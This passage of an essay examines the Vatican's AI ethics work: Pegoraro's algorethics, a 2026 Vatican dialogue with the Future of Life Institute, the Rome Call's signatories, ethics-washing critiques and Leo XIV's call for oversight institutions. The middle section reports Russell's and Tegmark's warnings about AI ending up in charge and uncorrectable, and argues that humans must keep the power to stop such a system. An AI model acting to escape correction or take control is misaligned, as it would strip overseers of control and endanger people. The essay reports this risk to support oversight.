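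"Cannot" could mean either that AI is unable to decide what is right or that people must not let it. In 2023 Pegoraro argued that AI is unable to. If that were all he meant, the warning would hardly be necessary. It makes more sense as a warning that people will hand over such decisions anyway and treat the machine's output as if it were a moral judgement, as the hospital staff in the example did when they went home and left the agent to choose between two patients.

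### The dialogue of 30 October 2026

In October 2026 Pegoraro hosted a dialogue at the Vatican between the Academy and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The dialogue gave the Vatican's AI commission a chance to meet experts, the Associated Press reported in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). The commission is a joint body of several Vatican departments. One of them, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, coordinates it in its first year, according to the dicastery's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time*.

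The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took part and published his improvised remarks the next day. Marcus (2026) writes in *Report from the Vatican* that before the group met Leo, it held a small private session with talks by Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Institute; Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist whose idea of uncertain machines resembles Benanti's; and Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal AI institute Mila. Tegmark suggested proposals the commission might make. Pisano argued that people mistake the present course of AI for an inevitable one. Marcus agreed with both, and most of all with Russell, that the current path is untenable.

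The public quotations are in *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* (Catholic Culture). Russell said the leading developers are trying to produce superhuman machines and admit there is "a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed. He wanted the world to change course and build systems guaranteed to remain under control. Tegmark quoted AI executives who predict that AI, not humans, will be in charge, and said the Vatican could help steer development onto a better path.

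Pegoraro said neither of these things. He said that the meeting was valuable because it brought different perspectives into dialogue, and that scientists, institutions and the Church share the question of how to keep AI at the service of the person and the common good. He neither endorsed nor disputed Russell's warning. He also did not address the risk in the 2023 lecture, in the interviews after his appointment or in his reported remarks at the Lateran Palace, so he does not appear to have taken a public position on it. Holding the meeting with Tegmark's institute showed that he thinks the warning deserves a hearing, but not that he agrees with it.

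Pegoraro's account of machines gives him no reason to dismiss Russell's warning. The warning applies to any very capable machine that pursues the wrong objective and that people can no longer correct, even if it has no conscience or autonomy in the ethical sense. If Pegoraro is right that machines can't question their criteria, such a machine couldn't recognize that its objective was wrong, so people would need to keep the power to stop it.

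Russell's goal conflicts with the way Pegoraro introduced algorethics. Turning the industry away from superhuman machines would be a severe restraint, while Pegoraro meant algorethics to guide innovation without restraining it. Leo was less reluctant to accept restraint when he addressed the group that day. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, Leo XIV (2026) called for institutions to put ethical principles into practice and said that people have a responsibility to reject applications of AI when necessary. He also valued a reliable system that serves the human person above an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. His position is closer to Russell's than Pegoraro's remarks were, although Leo was stating a priority and did not predict that anyone would lose control.

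## What the Foundation does, and whether signing changes how AI is built

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* for October 2022 to October 2023 describes a signature on the Rome Call as "a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design". If that is right, an organisation should change something after it signs, such as a course, a product or an internal rule. Universities are a good place to look first, because they publish what they teach.

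### Universities

In October 2022 the Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame in Indiana held a two-day Global University Summit on the Call. The Foundation counts 28 universities among the 40 institutions and more than 130 people who took part, while the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* gives 36 universities. The summit also ran online, which may explain the difference. Both name the same eight signatories: Notre Dame, Florida, Johannesburg, Navarra and Schiller International in Spain, Chuo in Japan, SWPS in Poland and the Catholic University of Croatia. These eight had also come to sign, so the other universities did not necessarily refuse.

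The universities promised fairly little. According to the University of Notre Dame, they would collaborate regularly, share updates and discuss ideas. The University of Florida (2022) said they would also share best practices, tools and teaching material. Participants in a brainstorming session suggested going further, with a common catalogue of courses and a joint effort to persuade accrediting bodies to make AI ethics compulsory, but nobody seems to have announced a course or curriculum that came out of these ideas. Florida's large teaching programme, AI Across the Curriculum, was already running when the university signed.

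*Summit explores role of ethics in development of artificial intelligence* (Sadowski, 2022) reports that Florida's provost, Joseph Glover, told the summit about software that lets university staff see whether a student is under stress or likely to drop out. Glover asked what he owed a student when he knew something about them that they might not know themselves. The Call's principle of privacy is a reason to leave such students alone, though its principle of inclusion may be a reason to help them. A rule at Florida about who may see these warnings, and when they must tell the student, would be the kind of evidence to look for, but Sadowski reports no such rule.

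Some effects on teaching would be hard to see from outside. Casey Fiesler, who teaches information science at the University of Colorado, argued at the summit that universities should stop treating ethics as a speciality separate from the rest of computing. A lecturer who took this advice might add a question about biased data to a programming exercise, which would not appear in a course catalogue.

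The Foundation continued to collect signatures from universities. In September 2023, the heads of Latin American universities, including the rector of Ecuador's University of Azuay, signed the Call during a visit to Pope Francis, according to Azuay's *Charting the path towards a more ethical future*. The Foundation's activity report includes a photograph of the occasion but doesn't give the number of signatures or list what the universities would do next.

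### Research and the University for Peace

Research was a small part of the Foundation's work that year. Its Study Centre had produced one paper, by Simona Bonini Baldini, on the use of AI in managing migration. She finished it in April 2023, and it was still awaiting publication six months later. For a second paper, the Centre planned to interview Germany's federal migration office and the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, among others. The plan was promising because a migration office decides individual cases, and researchers could have asked how the Call's principles would change those decisions.

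The Foundation's most definite teaching plan is a three-year agreement with the University for Peace (UPEACE), which works under a United Nations mandate. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2026 and allows for joint postgraduate teaching, seminars, exchanges of staff and students, and publications, but the partners must settle each programme separately. When Andrea Ciucci, the Foundation's secretary general, presented the agreement in Rome on 14 March, he also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue. The announcement, the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), includes no starting date or syllabus for the master's programme.

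The Academy, UPEACE's Rome centre and the Pontifical Lateran University also organised AI4Peace, a symposium they intend to hold every two years. Their call for papers, which the Foundation publicised in *AI4Peace 2026* (2026), starts from the conviction that AI systems are not ethically neutral. It points to design choices, datasets and "optimization objectives", the quantities engineers train a system to increase. This is close to Benanti's argument, but in engineering terms.

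The organisers asked for original research in 13 areas and promised that at least two experts would review each paper without knowing who wrote it. They also required submissions to align with their core values, according to INSEIT's *Official Call for Papers AI4Peace* (2026). That requirement might reasonably have made a researcher hesitate to submit evidence that an AI targeting system reduced civilian deaths. The symposium took place from 20 to 22 September, and Ciucci read out a message of good wishes from Pope Leo, as The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reports. It is too early to say whether the papers will influence anyone who builds AI.

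### Religions and companies

The Foundation has been most successful at bringing religious leaders together. Paglia signed the Call at the Vatican on 10 January 2023 alongside Eliezer Simha Weisz, of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah, who represented the head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace. Francis told the participants that it was unacceptable to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, 2023), a stronger position than any of the Call's six principles takes.

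In July 2024 the Foundation took the Call to a two-day event in Hiroshima, where it counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories and more than 150 participants. Benanti presented an addendum there on generative AI, which produces text and images. *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*, a report on the US bishops' website, summarises the addendum as a demand for sustained commitment to using such systems for humanity's good, which is no more specific than the Call.

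Among companies, the networking firm Cisco had signed by then. The chip designer Qualcomm followed in June 2025 and Salesforce that October.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have signed the Rome Call. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the big technology companies that signed before Salesforce, and the Foundation's news pages show no new company since. People from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did attend a three-day meeting at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, in July 2026, according to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026). That meeting produced a "Rome Declaration" on international security, which is a separate document from the Rome Call.

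The three absences matter because these companies train language models that other firms can build on. When a business-software firm builds a product on such a model, the model's developer has already made many of the ethical choices. Part of the design stage that the Call emphasizes may therefore have happened at a company that never signed.

### What a voluntary pledge can do

Israel's Chief Rabbinate, an Emirati religious forum, a UN agency, Microsoft and the University of Johannesburg have all signed the Call, though no parliament could pass a law that binds every one of them. Ciucci defends the Call on these grounds, as a method of dialogue as well as a statement of principles. He says that institutions, universities, religious communities and technology companies need places where they can engage with one another. The Academy made a modest claim for the Call from the start. Axios' *Catholic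 leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) reports that a spokesperson described it in February 2020 as a "first step toward awareness and engagement".

By that standard the Call has achieved something, and its vocabulary has spread too. In June 2026 the interfaith organisation Religions for Peace reprinted the six principles as "Principles of Algor-Ethics" in its *AI Thematic Dialogue summary*. The summary improves on the original by explaining reliability as consistent, accurate and trustworthy results. But it defines algor-ethics only as "the ethical use of AI" and leaves out design, the more distinctive half of the idea.

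Politicians have also simplified the word's meaning. In *padre Benanti sostituisce Amato alla commissione algoritmi*, a thread on an Italian mailing list, Giuseppe Attardi, writing as Beppe (2024), complained that Meloni spoke of giving algorithms an ethics, although Benanti writes that this is impossible. Attardi says that when he told Benanti people were misunderstanding him, Benanti threw up his hands and replied that he would have to write another book. This is only Attardi's account, and he also suspected Benanti of taking advantage of the confusion. Still, if the prime minister who took algorethics to the UN had misunderstood it, the word's popularity is weak evidence that the idea has spread.

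The best argument for the pledge is probably about education. A student who discusses Glover's problem in class this year may be designing software for a bank in 2032, and nobody will trace her decisions to a document her university signed before she arrived. So the lack of a visible effect on products after six years does not prove that there is none. But the argument holds only if the universities have taught something new, and four years after the summit there is little sign that they have.

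### The charge of ethics washing

Critics quickly accused the signatories of "ethics washing", which means adopting ethical language to improve a company's image or avoid regulation without changing what the company does. Three days after the signing, The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the six principles were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's own. The article acknowledged that the Call encourages new regulation, but criticised it for proposing no mechanism and placing no restriction on risky technologies such as facial recognition. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said in Axios's launch-day report that technology companies need binding, detailed policies that hold them accountable.

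Nobody has shown that Microsoft or IBM signed to avoid regulation, or that the Call delayed or weakened any law. IBM was openly asking for "targeted regulation" at the time. The Next Web argued that large companies now expect rules and want to shape them, but this is a suspicion about motives that could apply to almost anything a company says about regulation.

A more modest version of the charge does not assume bad faith. Signing takes little effort, and a careless company can do it as easily as a careful one, so a customer who learns that a supplier has signed learns very little about the supplier's products.

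The journalist Andrea Capocci made a different objection in the newspaper *Il manifesto* in January 2024, after Benanti became head of an Italian government commission on algorithms. In a passage quoted in the thread that Beppe joined, Capocci wrote that Benanti's position does not bother the big technology companies. Capocci argued that talking about ethics draws attention away from their economic power, which calls for action on tax, privacy and labour law.

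This describes the Rome Call quite well, since the Call never mentions tax or market power. It is less fair to Benanti and Leo, who have both since criticised the concentration of power over AI. Even so, the economist Daron Acemoglu thought Leo's encyclical didn't go far enough. *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (Acemoglu, 2026) argues for measures such as antitrust enforcement, regulation of autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that supports people.

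### What signatories must do

AI and Faith, an organisation that studies AI from religious perspectives, has criticised the Call's text in detail. Its research director compared the 2020 wording with statements from more than 30 other bodies and found over 40 categories of principle, many of them missing from the Call. The main criticism in AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics* is that the Call has no accountability clause and sets no consequences for signatories that violate it. The Foundation's later wording adds the word "accountability" but no penalty.

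The research director also compares the Call to Jewish law. The Torah forbids work on the sabbath but barely defines it, and later rabbis listed 39 categories of forbidden work. The Call's drafters may know what they mean by "reliable", but nobody has written a similar list for programmers to consult.

The Foundation asks more of organisations than the Call's text suggests. According to its *Join Us* page, they must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote the Call among their partners and commit to reporting on their initiatives. The Foundation also wants applicants to have no policies incompatible with the principles. These conditions are sensible, but the Foundation does not seem to have published any signatory's commitments or reports, and there is no sign of an outside audit or a procedure for expelling anyone. It is unclear who would check whether a signatory later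 adopted an incompatible policy, or what would happen if it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a binding law that applies to companies whether or not they volunteer. It requires large developers of the most advanced AI, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

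If an advanced model causes a serious safety incident, the Act requires its developer to tell the state within 72 hours, and a court can later establish whether it met that deadline. Under the Call, the developer should act responsibly, but people could argue for years about whether it had.

But the Act is much narrower than the Call. It does nothing for a borrower turned down by a bank's software, or for a patient whose appointment an AI agent has moved. It also doesn't require independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois as the first state to require them annually of large developers, starting in 2028. Voluntary principles could be useful in the large area that such laws don't cover, if somebody made them precise enough to check.

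### Looking for an effect

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2021* listed the Vatican's AI ethics plan among the five AI-ethics stories that drew the most attention in 2020. The ranking is good evidence that the launch was news, but it doesn't show whether any signatory built anything differently.

Another story on the same list is a more plausible example of the Call's influence. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software, and the Call singles out facial recognition. But IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced the decision in a letter to members of the US Congress about racial justice and policing, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. He appealed to IBM's own Principles of Trust and Transparency, which are older than the Call. The Call may have helped someone inside IBM win the argument,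 but there is no public evidence that it did.

There is no documented case of a signatory changing a design, cancelling a product or adopting an internal rule because of the Rome Call. The Foundation's activity report describes meetings, signatures and plans, but no such changes. Salesforce spoke of "deepening" a commitment it said it already had.

Comparing signatories with other companies wouldn't show whether signing changes how they build AI, because the Foundation looks for signatories that have already shown, through concrete actions, that they want to invest in AI ethics. Suppose that 80% of signatories review their products for bias and only 50% of similar companies do. The whole difference could have existed before anyone signed. To find an effect, a researcher would need to know what each company did before and after signing, and preferably what comparable companies did over the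 same years.

Much simpler evidence would also help, such as a company's release checklist that cites the Call, or the minutes of a meeting where someone invoked it and the company then dropped a feature. The Foundation already asks signatories to report on their work, so it could start by publishing their reports.

### Leo's call for institutions

Pope Leo gave a similar diagnosis on 30 October 2026, when he addressed the AI experts whom the Academy had invited to the Vatican. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him in English as saying that "we already know many of the ethical principles" that should guide AI. He said that institutions that can put them into practice are missing, especially effective international ones, and called this perhaps the most urgent challenge.

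In the Italian text of the speech, Leo XIV says such institutions would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability. People could then examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm. The Foundation provides none of this now. It could help write shared standards, since it already has companies and universities to consult, but it would make a poor independent overseer of signatories it recruits and wants to keep.

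Peter Kirchschläger, a theologian who advises the Vatican's department for human development, made a more definite proposal in Kathpress' *Ethiker Kirchschläger*, an interview published a week after Leo's speech. He accused technology companies of ethics washing and called their voluntary commitments insufficient. He wants a UN agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to check compliance and punish violations. States would have to agree to create it, and neither the Academy nor the pope can force them to.

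On 16 November the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed a memorandum to strengthen their cooperation on the ethics of AI. They had already signed one in 2023. The RenAIssance Foundation says interreligious dialogue is central to the new agreement. The Foundation's announcement does not mention standards or oversight.
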